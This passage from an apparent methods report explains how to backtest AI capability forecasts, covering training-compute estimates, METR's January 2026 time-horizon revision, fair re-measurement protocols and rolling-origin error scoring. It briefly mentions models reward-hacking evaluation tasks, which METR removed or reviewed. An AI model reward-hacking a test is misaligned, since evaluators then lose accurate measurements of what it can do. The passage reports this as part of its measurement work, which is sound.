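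Epoch AI ran a stricter check, estimating growth only from models released before GPT-3. It found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates imply about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and the true figure probably lies between them. But the test was only pseudo-out-of-sample, because it used the 2024 database and the 2024 definition of a frontier model. A forecaster in 2020 would have had fewer compute estimates to work from, and the growth rate OpenAI had published was much faster.

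Estimates of the doubling time of training compute lengthened after OpenAI's analysis mostly because they included later models, rather than because old figures were corrected. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly the years OpenAI had covered, they estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models, close to OpenAI's 3.4 months. Adding the years up to early 2022 lengthened their estimate to 5.7 months. Orphanides and van Norden found the same pattern in estimates of the output gap, which changed more because of hindsight about the trend than because of revised data.

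The cause was similar too. OpenAI's series ended shortly after DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, with an exceptional amount of compute. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the growth rate OpenAI had estimated, it would have needed more than 500 times as much. Epoch AI later found that leaving out AlphaGo Zero and a related system raised its estimate of growth in training compute since 2018 from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

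The definition of a large model also had a large effect on estimated growth. Using the same 2024 data and the same years, Epoch AI got growth of 3.7-fold a year under its old definition and 5.3-fold under its new one. A backtest should therefore use the definition current at each origin, or use one definition throughout that the analyst fixed in her plan.

### How to run the test

For each origin, the analyst can proceed as follows:

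1. List every model released by that date that meets her inclusion rule, whether or not anyone had estimated its compute.
2. For each model, take the latest estimate published by the origin. Record its source, method and uncertainty as stated at the time.
3. If there was no estimate, leave the model out of the calculation but keep it on the list as missing.
4. Make the forecast many times, each time drawing every model's compute at random from its range of uncertainty.
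5. Repeat the test with today's estimates for the same models, then again with the models whose estimates arrived late.

In step 5, the change from the original test to the first repeat shows the effect of revising the estimates, and the change from the first repeat to the second shows the effect of adding the late ones. GPT-4.5 could affect the first repeat, because its estimate may have been several times too low. GPT-4 affects the second for any origin between its release and the first published estimate of its training compute.

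For step 4, if an estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor $k$ of the truth, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation in powers of ten is

$$s = \frac{\log_{10} k}{1.645}$$

This gives 0.29 for Confident estimates, 0.61 for Likely ones and 0.91 for Speculative ones. Drawing each model separately assumes the errors are unrelated. If many estimates rely on the same guess about utilization, the analyst should vary that guess for all of them together.

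When compute is the target, she also has to decide in advance which estimate will count as the outcome. The GPT-5 prediction market has a sensible rule. If OpenAI publishes no figure, the market resolves using the first credible estimate in a named database, and later revisions don't count.

### Why missing estimates are not random

Leaving out models with no compute estimate keeps later information out of the test, but the remaining models may be a misleading sample. Estimates are missing because particular companies stopped disclosing details, and those companies build many of the most capable models. The gaps can therefore bias the trend as well as make it less certain. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed systems.

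Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models that probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training gives no specific figure for eight of them. All eight are from OpenAI or Google, including the reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI didn't infer their training compute from benchmarks because reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which raises their scores. An analyst studying the September 2024 jump would therefore have no training-compute figure for o1, one of the models she most wants to explain.

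Missing estimates can make growth look slower than it is. Suppose frontier compute grows fivefold a year, but over two years the best model with a public estimate goes from six months behind the frontier to twelve. The public record then shows only 18 months of growth in those two years, or about 3.3-fold a year.

Something like this may have happened recently. A 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run should have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. Developers may have held off on larger runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or they may have completed them without disclosing enough for an estimate. We can't tell which from the known runs alone.

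Missing compute estimates can also make compute look more closely tied to capability than it is. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so including it weakens the measured relationship. If a dataset omits GPT-5 because it has no estimate but keeps models that fit the usual pattern, the relationship will look too strong. Estimating GPT-5's compute from its benchmark scores would make this worse, because that method assumes the usual relationship holds.

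A better approach is to run the test with low and high values for each missing model, using only evidence available at the origin. For o1, the low value could be an estimate for GPT-4o, its presumed base model, and the high value could be based on the number of chips OpenAI was thought to have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of five leading developers' total computing capacity, which could help set such limits. Epoch AI launched the explorer on 9 September 2026, so its figures can't be used for earlier origins. If the conclusion differs between the low and high values, the compute record for that date is too incomplete to support it.

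## Re-measuring older models with later tests and better elicitation

Anyone with access to an old model can run it again on a new test or with better tools, and the results may differ a lot from those seen when the model came out. A backtest needs both the old and new scores, for different purposes.

### Two columns for every model

Whether an indicator would have given a warning depends on the scores that were public at the time. Working out when AI systems first had an ability requires the best measurement made since, because an early test may have missed what a model could do. The analyst should therefore keep two columns for every model. The first holds the latest score published on or before the forecast origin, so it may be blank at one origin and filled at the next. The second holds the best measurement available today and is the same for every origin.

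Write $x_m(t)$ for model $m$'s entry in the first column at origin $t$, $x^*_m$ for its entry in the second, and $r_m$ for its release date. If the alarm is set at a threshold $c$, then

$$t_{\text{warning}} = \min\{t : \max_m x_m(t) \ge c\}, \qquad t_{\text{ability}} = \min\{r_m : x^*_m \ge c\}$$

The difference between the two dates is how late the warning came. Take an alarm set at a METR time horizon of 150 minutes. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5 at 138 minutes, just too low. The alarm would have gone off on 19 November, when METR published 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But in January 2026 METR re-estimated GPT-5 at 214 minutes. On that evidence a model had passed the threshold in August, and the warning came more than three months late. (The new estimate for GPT-5 has an interval from 117 to 480 minutes, so the August date is not certain.)

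An analyst who used the later value as a predictor would date the alarm to August and credit the indicator with three months of warning that nobody received. Her trend forecasts would change too. If she forecast from August 2025 by drawing a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the result would depend on which measurements she used. With the time horizons METR had published under its original method, 5.4 and 138 minutes, the time horizon doubles every 188 days and reaches about 9 hours a year later. The same extrapolation with the January 2026 values for the same two models, 3.5 and 214 minutes, gives a doubling every 148 days and a time horizon of about 20 hours a year later.

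Using the first column to date an ability causes the opposite error. If evaluators tested a model badly in 2024 and its successor well in 2025, an ability that both models had will seem to arrive with the successor.

The best later measurement is not always the highest one. If a better scaffold raises a model's score on the same tasks, and the model didn't cheat, then the model could do more than people thought. But if the tasks change, the analyst should prefer the better set of tasks, even if it lowers the score. She should also allow for luck, because the highest of twenty noisy results will usually overstate what the model can do.

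A later measurement can also rely on techniques that nobody had when the model came out. If a scaffold from 2026 gets a 2024 model to finish a task, the model had the potential in 2024, but people may not have been able to use it then. The analyst can therefore record when each technique became public. She can also use the second column to score forecasts if her written plan specified this in advance.

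### METR's revision of January 2026

METR's move from the first version of its time horizon to version 1.1 is the best-documented case of re-measurement in AI. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 existing tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long a person needs, and 13 both. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could easily *reward-hack* (get a high score on without doing the work). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

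METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one under the old version. The table shows the seven leading models for which it listed both the old and new values.

| Model | Old estimate in minutes (interval) | New estimate in minutes (interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
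| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Only one new estimate, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, falls outside its old interval. But every change steepens the trend, because the estimates for the two oldest models fell and those for all the newer ones rose.

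| Models included | Old doubling time | New doubling time | Old growth per year | New growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× | 17× |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR didn't re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both trends. An indicator of acceleration, such as one that compares the rate of doubling since 2023 with the long-run rate, would change much more. The recent rate was 19% faster than the long-run rate on the old values and 50% faster on the new ones.

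The two trends since 2023 don't use exactly the same models, but the change between them probably comes from the new estimates rather than the list of models. A line fitted only to the seven models in the first table has a doubling time of 174 days with the old values and 138 days with the new ones, the same proportional fall as between the two trends.

METR points out that its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were in both versions. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, the new series measures a slightly different quantity, which fits with Costa's finding that the revision widened the differences between models.

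The GPT-4 estimates may have changed so much because they fall in a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do about half of the 3-minute tasks can therefore do nearly half of the 20-minute ones, so changing a few tasks can shift its estimated time horizon a lot. For the same reason, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows the two increases as the same size.

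A backtest also has to reproduce what people could reasonably conclude from the old numbers. About twelve days after GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back at her forecast from 14 January 2026, about two weeks before METR's revision. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because she wasn't sure whether the trend had sped up. Using the revised series to backtest either forecast would remove much of the doubt the forecaster faced at the time.

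### Separating the tasks from the software

METR changed the tasks and the software together, so the old and new estimates alone can't show which change had the larger effect. To find out, it ran three models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
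|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the tasks first and the software second gives a rise of 23% from the tasks and then 3% from the software. In the other order, the software lowers the estimate by 17% and the tasks then raise it by 53%. Both routes end at 119 minutes, and there's no reason to prefer one of them. A simple solution is to average the two on a logarithmic scale. Let $H_{ij}$ be the time horizon, where $i$ is 0 for the old tasks and 1 for the new ones, and $j$ does the same for the software. Then

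$$\text{task effect} = \sqrt{\frac{H_{10}}{H_{00}} \cdot \frac{H_{11}}{H_{01}}}, \qquad \text{software effect} = \sqrt{\frac{H_{01}}{H_{00}} \cdot \frac{H_{11}}{H_{10}}}$$

and the two effects multiply to give the total change, $H_{11}/H_{00}$.

| Model | Task effect | Software effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −26% | −26% | −46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2% | +4% | +2% |
| o3 | +37% | −8% | +27% |

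METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. That fits o3, whose rise came from the new tasks. It fits GPT-4o less well, because the software seems to have affected that model's result as much as the tasks did. But the GPT-4o figures are rough. METR rounded the results on the new tasks to whole minutes, so a difference between 5 and 6 minutes could be mostly rounding.

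Comparing results task by task gives firmer evidence. On the old tasks, both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. METR also tested two other models on the old tasks. With the new software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270.

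METR ran the first GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its 35% fall therefore can't be due to the switch to Inspect, and must come from the tasks or from chance variation between runs.

### Corrections after January

The mistake that METR fixed on 3 March 2026 was in the arithmetic, so the fix required no new runs. METR's curve has a slope $\beta$ for each model, and the fitting procedure was supposed to choose the slope and time horizon that made the observed successes and failures most likely. In fact it maximized

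$$10 \times (\text{log-likelihood}) - \beta^2$$

for each model. Statisticians call a penalty like this *regularization*. It favors small slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so its time horizon came out too high. For weak models the error tended to go the other way. The correction therefore flattened the trend a little, after the January revision had steepened it.

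Because a correction like this uses saved results, it can be applied to models that nobody can run any more. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, which an analyst can use to update all the old estimates for her second column. In the first column, she keeps the mistake for every origin before 3 March.

The estimates also depend on reasonable choices of method. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which had flattened the fitted curve and raised the original estimate. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

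*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An indicator based on growth is therefore more reliable than one triggered at a fixed number of hours, at least while the tasks stay the same. When METR changed the tasks, the doubling time since 2023 changed by a fifth.

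Within weeks of the enlarged task set's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. METR's log of changes lists new models in April and May but no further corrections. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published another update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations. An analyst should record these results as a third version and check which older models METR ran on the new tasks before combining these results with the earlier ones.

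### How much elicitation can matter

Better elicitation can change a score far more than METR's new software did. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems that people have checked for fairness. They used a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file-editing tool, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

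The best scaffolds usually give a model more computing power or more ways to act. Many are also tailored to the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, so some of the gain behind the 62.2% score might not carry over to other software work. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve nearly twice as many of these problems as it did with the simple scaffold.

In the example indicator plan, a release counts as a jump if it at least doubles the previous best odds of success on half the benchmarks. Going from 33% to 62.2% multiplies the odds by 3.3. An analyst who compared an old model on a simple scaffold with a new one on a highly tuned scaffold could record a jump on this benchmark even if the two models were equally capable.

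Pimpale and colleagues make one forecast from their own simple runs and another that adds the best public scores. The public scores come closer to what the best systems could do, but they are harder to compare with each other than the simple runs are, because nearly every one comes from a different scaffold.

A small gain from elicitation may only mean that few people have worked on it. For January 2026, the two forecasts were 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 11 points apart on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap on Cybench is smaller because far less effort had gone into that benchmark. In such cases the second column is best read as a minimum.

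Researchers knew well before 2025 that they could improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. In 2022, for example, they found that large language models solved many more arithmetic problems when prompted to write out their working. Developers have since trained models to do this unprompted. The same prompt would now probably help an old model much more than a new one, so using it on both would make progress between them look slower.

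### What can bias a re-measurement

Companies withdraw old models, often with little notice. METR could run the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks only because OpenAI had not yet removed them. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can improve the estimate of its capabilities. Models with openly available weights stay available, so analysts may eventually measure them better than closed models that were stronger at release. An analyst can use a similar model in place of a withdrawn one, but has to label the result as a substitute.

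An old model may also do badly because the new software doesn't suit it. Current scaffolds require a model to call tools in a fixed format, which early models never learned to do. METR left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. GPT-4o could use the new software, but its time horizon on the old tasks was about a third shorter with it. If new software lowers mainly the older models' results, the measured trend becomes steeper even though progress was no faster.

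Evaluators also tend to put more work into the newest models. For a new release, METR staff adapt the scaffold to the model, check whether it ran out of tokens and have several people review suspected reward hacks. This takes at least one to two weeks. An old model that someone reruns to complete a chart is unlikely to get the same attention. The bias can also favor the older model, for example if it is popular and has had two years of public tuning while its successor came out last week.

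The tasks can also favor one generation of models. METR acknowledges that its staff mostly write tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in one or two years, and that this could introduce selection bias. Tasks written in 2025 are therefore aimed at models from 2026 and 2027, even when they are used to test a model from 2023. Most of the long tasks also lack a measured completion time. In version 1.1, METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

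Newer models may also have trained on a test that didn't exist when older models were finished. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving these out changes the time horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but cuts it from almost 12 hours to just over 7 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which the model was unusually good caused the drop. That seems plausible, since nearly all of the gap comes from a few problems about optimizing code. Even so, a comparison between old and new models should give the result with and without public tasks.

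### A protocol for a fair re-measurement

A fair re-measurement gives every model the same opportunity and changes one thing at a time:

1. **Choose the models by a rule.** For example, include every model that held the record at its release, and a few that didn't. Record the exact version of each. If a model is no longer available, leave its new value blank or label the substitute.
2. **Fix the tasks before running anything.** Record when someone wrote each task and whether it is public, so that readers can compare results on tasks from before and after a model's release.
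3. **Set aside development tasks.** Use them to choose prompts and scaffolds, and never tune on the tasks that count. This prevents the best of many setups from winning by luck.
4. **Run every model twice, once on a simple common scaffold and once on the best setup found for it.** Allow the same staff time and computing budget for each search. For an old model, the search should include the scaffold that evaluators used when it came out.
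5. **Use the same number of attempts and the same checks.** Make sure that no model fails because it ran out of tokens or could not use the tool format. Look for reward hacks in old and new results alike.
6. **Link the new test to the old one.** Run several models, from weak to strong, on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, as METR did with three.
7. **Fit all the results with one method.** Then publish the raw results and keep the old estimates beside the new ones, with the date of each.

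The analyst enters the results in the second column, and in the first only for origins on or after the day of publication.

Few groups could do this for every model. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per model, rerunning 14 models one after another would take 14 to 28 weeks, and testing two scaffolds would take longer. An analyst with a small budget should start with models that developers are about to withdraw, because she can still test the others next year. After those, the most useful models to retest are the oldest and newest in the period she is studying, since errors at the ends of a series change its slope the most.

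## Running the test from a series of past dates

Once the analyst has a vintage for each past date, she can start making forecasts. A rolling-origin evaluation repeats one routine at every forecast origin:

1. Choose the origins by a rule, such as the first day of every quarter. Origins placed just before famous releases would test the method only on surprises.
2. Load the vintage for the first origin.
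3. Redo every step that depends on data. This includes choosing the frontier models, fitting any index, fitting the trend and setting any adjustable numbers in the method.
4. Forecast several horizons, such as 3, 6 and 12 months, with an interval for each, and save the results.
5. Move to the next origin and start again from step 2.
6. After the last origin, load the outcomes and score the errors separately for each horizon.

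Analysts most often take shortcuts at step 3, because the list of frontier models looks like a fact rather than an estimate. Suppose a model joins the list if it beats the previous record by at least 10%. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 beat the March version by 57% on METR's original estimates, but by only 3% on the January 2026 estimates. An analyst who takes the list from today's table would therefore leave out a model that a forecaster in 2025 would have included.

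Step 6 needs a decision about which version of the outcome counts. Gonçalves, McCracken and Yao (2024), in *Bootstrapping out-of-sample predictability tests with real-time data*, build this choice into their notation for economic forecasts. In the terms used here, the error for origin $t$ and horizon $h$ is

$$e^{(r)}_{t,h} = \log_2 y^{(r)}_{t+h} - \log_2 \hat{y}_{t+h\mid t}$$

where $r$ is 1 for the first published value of the outcome, 2 for the second, and so on. The logarithms suit quantities that grow by multiplying, such as METR's time horizon. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

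The vintage also mixes versions, because its oldest figures may have been revised several times while its newest have not been revised at all. Gonçalves and colleagues follow the common practice of fitting their models to the whole vintage, but they point out that other economists fit only to first releases. An analyst who wants to predict METR's first published estimates could do the same. She would then learn the trend from the kind of number she is trying to predict, but would ignore corrections that a forecaster at the time had already seen.

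### Windows, delays and weights

An *expanding window* uses all the data up to the origin, so each fit uses more data than the last. A *sliding window* uses only the most recent stretch, such as the last two years. Expanding windows give steadier estimates and work better when growth is constant, while sliding windows adapt faster when growth changes but also react to noise. For AI, the choice of window can matter more than the choice of curve. In March 2025, METR's estimated doubling time was 212 days using all the models since 2019 and 104 days using only those from 2024.

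If she uses a sliding window, she should fix its length in her plan. Alternatively, she can choose the length anew at each origin, using the one that would have given the best forecasts up to then.

The first forecast origin has to come late enough that the method has sufficient earlier data to fit. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from them how noisy the series is. Requiring more data before the first forecast makes the early forecasts better but leaves fewer forecasts to test. METR's January 2026 estimates covered 11 models that it counted as state of the art. If the method needs six models to start, only five remain for it to forecast.

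Because of publication delay, every forecast has to cover more time than its stated horizon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR added its time horizon on 19 December. A three-month forecast made on 1 December therefore had to start from the measurement of an older model and also cover the time since that model's release. Some outcomes are never measured. METR's page names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The plan should specify how to handle forecasts whose outcomes nobody measures.

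Evenly spaced forecast origins give every day equal weight. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, so monthly origins over that year would score nearly the same forecast twelve times. An analyst could instead make one forecast per record-setting release, which gives busy periods more weight and nearly removes quiet ones. This suits a reader who wants to know how good the next record will be, while evenly spaced origins suit one who might consult the forecast at any time.

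### Measuring the errors

With base-2 logarithms, an error of 1 in either direction means the forecast was off by a factor of two. Measuring errors in minutes would give the newest models far more weight than all the others, because their time horizons are so much longer. The average error shows whether a method tends to forecast too low or too high, and the average absolute error shows how far off it usually is.

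In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's results, though, a doubling of the time horizon between 2 and 30 minutes was a much smaller step in difficulty than one at several hours. A backtest with origins in both 2023, when time horizons were a few minutes, and 2025 should therefore report the two periods separately. Nguyen and Fithian also estimate each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly match METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's doublings may therefore be a reasonable measure of ability even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a model can do.

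An error in dates can be more useful for planning. If a trend doubles every $D$ days and its forecast is $e$ doublings too low, the forecast reaches the observed level about $e \times D$ days late. The same error in doublings is therefore a longer delay for a slow trend than for a fast one. If a forecast level has not been reached by the end of the data, the analyst knows only that the true date is later than the last observation, and she should record it that way. If she leaves those cases out, she keeps only the forecasts of events that came early.

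An 80% interval should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. The share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals is their *coverage*. A forecaster can get good coverage from very wide intervals, so she should also report their average width. She should check coverage at each horizon too, because intervals that are too wide at three months and too narrow at a year can have the right coverage on average.

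These numbers mean little without a simple baseline. The easiest baseline forecasts no change, but any method that expects growth will beat it when AI is improving quickly. A better one starts from the latest record and continues the long-run growth rate. The analyst should also include rival curves. METR's original study reported an $R^2$ of 0.98 for its exponential trend, meaning the fitted line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) objects that METR compared alternatives only informally. METR replies on its own page that linear and hyperbolic curves fit much worse. A rolling test of all three curves would provide better evidence of which one forecasts best, because a close fit to past data doesn't settle that.

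### What 8,212 forecasts of technology costs showed

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran one of the most thorough tests of this kind. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polystyrene. From each possible forecast date, they fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year of the series. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they analyzed the 6,391 made no more than 20 years ahead.

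The method needs very little. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the cost in year $t$ and $m$ the number of past changes. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat{\mu}\tau, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average change of the last $m$ years. Farmer and Lafond assume that costs follow a *random walk with drift*, in which each year adds the true average change $\mu$ plus a random shock that never fades. A more traditional approach fits a line to all the points and forecasts from the line, which treats a good year as a temporary deviation. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

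The error in such a forecast has two sources:

$$y_{t+\tau} - \hat{y}_{t+\tau} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + (\text{the sum of } \tau \text{ future shocks})$$

If shocks are independent with variance $K^2$, the second part has variance $\tau K^2$. The estimate $\hat{\mu}$ averages $m$ past shocks, so its variance is $K^2/m$, and multiplying the mistake by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. The total is

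$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With five past changes, the variance is $1.2K^2$ one year ahead, $10K^2$ at five years and $100K^2$ at twenty. With sixteen, it is about $1.06K^2$, $6.6K^2$ and $45K^2$. Beyond $m$ years ahead, error in the estimated growth rate adds more to the variance than future shocks do. If a forecaster extrapolates two years of data five years ahead, the accuracy therefore depends mostly on how well those two years represent the long run.

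Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the noise they had estimated from the same five changes, so that they could combine volatile technologies with steady ones. A noise estimate from so little data is unreliable. With $m$ changes, this multiplies the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for five changes and 1.15 for sixteen, and has no finite value for three. Intervals built from a handful of AI releases have the same problem.

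The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their squares averaged about twice the predicted size, probably because good and bad years come in runs, so shocks add up faster than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for these runs and set it at 0.63 to match the errors. A separate estimate from the cost series gave 0.25. Because they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. The match in how the errors grow across 20 horizons is more convincing, since one parameter could not easily produce it by accident.

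Longer windows also gave smaller errors, up to the 16 changes examined in detail. This suggests that most technologies improve at fairly stable rates and supports using expanding windows by default, but it doesn't show that AI growth rates are stable.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. In an AI backtest, the comparable mistake would be to test trend forecasts only on benchmarks where scores kept rising.

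Long series also contribute far more forecasts than short ones. A series of $T$ years gives $(T-m-1)(T-m)/2$ forecasts, so the 79-year record of American milk costs produced 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, almost a third. Sorbitol, a sweetener with eight years of data, produced three. Farmer and Lafond checked that the results stayed qualitatively the same when each technology had equal weight. An analyst who pools several AI benchmarks should run the same check.

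### Why many forecasts can amount to a few

Forecasts from neighboring origins cover mostly the same period. A twelve-month forecast made on 1 January and another made on 1 February have eleven months in common. If an unexpectedly capable model is released that June, both forecasts will be too low.

Suppose an analyst makes 24 monthly forecasts, each a year ahead, and every month brings an independent shock of the same size. Leaving aside mistakes in the growth rate, she can learn about as much about the method's average error from these 24 errors as from 2.4 independent ones. Standard significance tests that treat the 24 errors as independent would make her far too confident. Overlap in the fitting windows makes the errors even more correlated.

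She could keep only origins a full year apart, but a five-year record would then yield very few forecasts. Farmer and Lafond kept all of theirs and used simulations to judge the results. Many times over, they generated an artificial cost history for each technology, with the same length, average change and noise as the real one, then ran the test on these histories and recorded the errors. The artificial forecasts overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the spread of results shows how much could be due to chance. For AI, the simulation should also copy the irregular release dates and the publication delays.

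Rival methods also tend to make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, which treats cost as falling steadily over time, with Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. The two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The analyst should therefore compare methods at the same origins, using the difference between their errors at each one. If one method's average error comes from 2023 and the other's from 2025, the gap may only reflect which year was easier to forecast.

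According to Gonçalves and colleagues, revisions can also make standard tests of whether one method beats another very unreliable on vintages, because revisions change the fitted coefficients, the inputs and the outcomes. They propose a *bootstrap*, which repeats the test on many resampled versions of the data and treats the newest, still unrevised figures in each vintage separately. This method assumes that revisions follow the same pattern in every vintage and stop after a fixed number of releases. METR's large, irregular revisions don't meet those assumptions, so an AI analyst can't use the method unchanged.

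### One forecast origin worked by hand

Take an origin of 31 March 2025 and forecast METR's time horizon for two later models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The latest record was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February. METR's table of old and new estimates, from January 2026, gives its original value as 56 minutes. GPT-5 came out 164 days after it and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after it. If $D$ is the doubling time in days, the forecast for a model released $d$ days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is

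$$\hat{H} = 56 \times 2^{\,d/D}$$

METR's long-run doubling time was about seven months (212 days). A faster alternative is four months (about 122 days). The first published outcomes were 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the January 2026 revision changed them to 214 and 320.

| Doubling time | Model | Forecast (minutes) | Error against first value (doublings) | Error against revised value (doublings) |
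|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | GPT-5 | 96 | +0.53 | +1.16 |
| 7 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | 137 | +1.08 | +1.23 |
| 4 months | GPT-5 | 142 | −0.05 | +0.59 |
| 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | 265 | +0.13 | +0.27 |

The four-month trend looks almost perfect when scored on the first values, but its forecast for GPT-5 was much too low against the revised ones. The seven-month trend's forecasts were less than half the revised values for both models.

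But neither the starting value nor the faster trend comes from the data available in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published that month, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 59 minutes. (Its abstract rounds this to "around 50".) The four-month figure comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which is dated July and describes the acceleration in 2024 only as possible. The March paper gave a doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models but warned that extrapolating from so few models would not be robust. The next table starts from 59 minutes and adds the 104-day trend.

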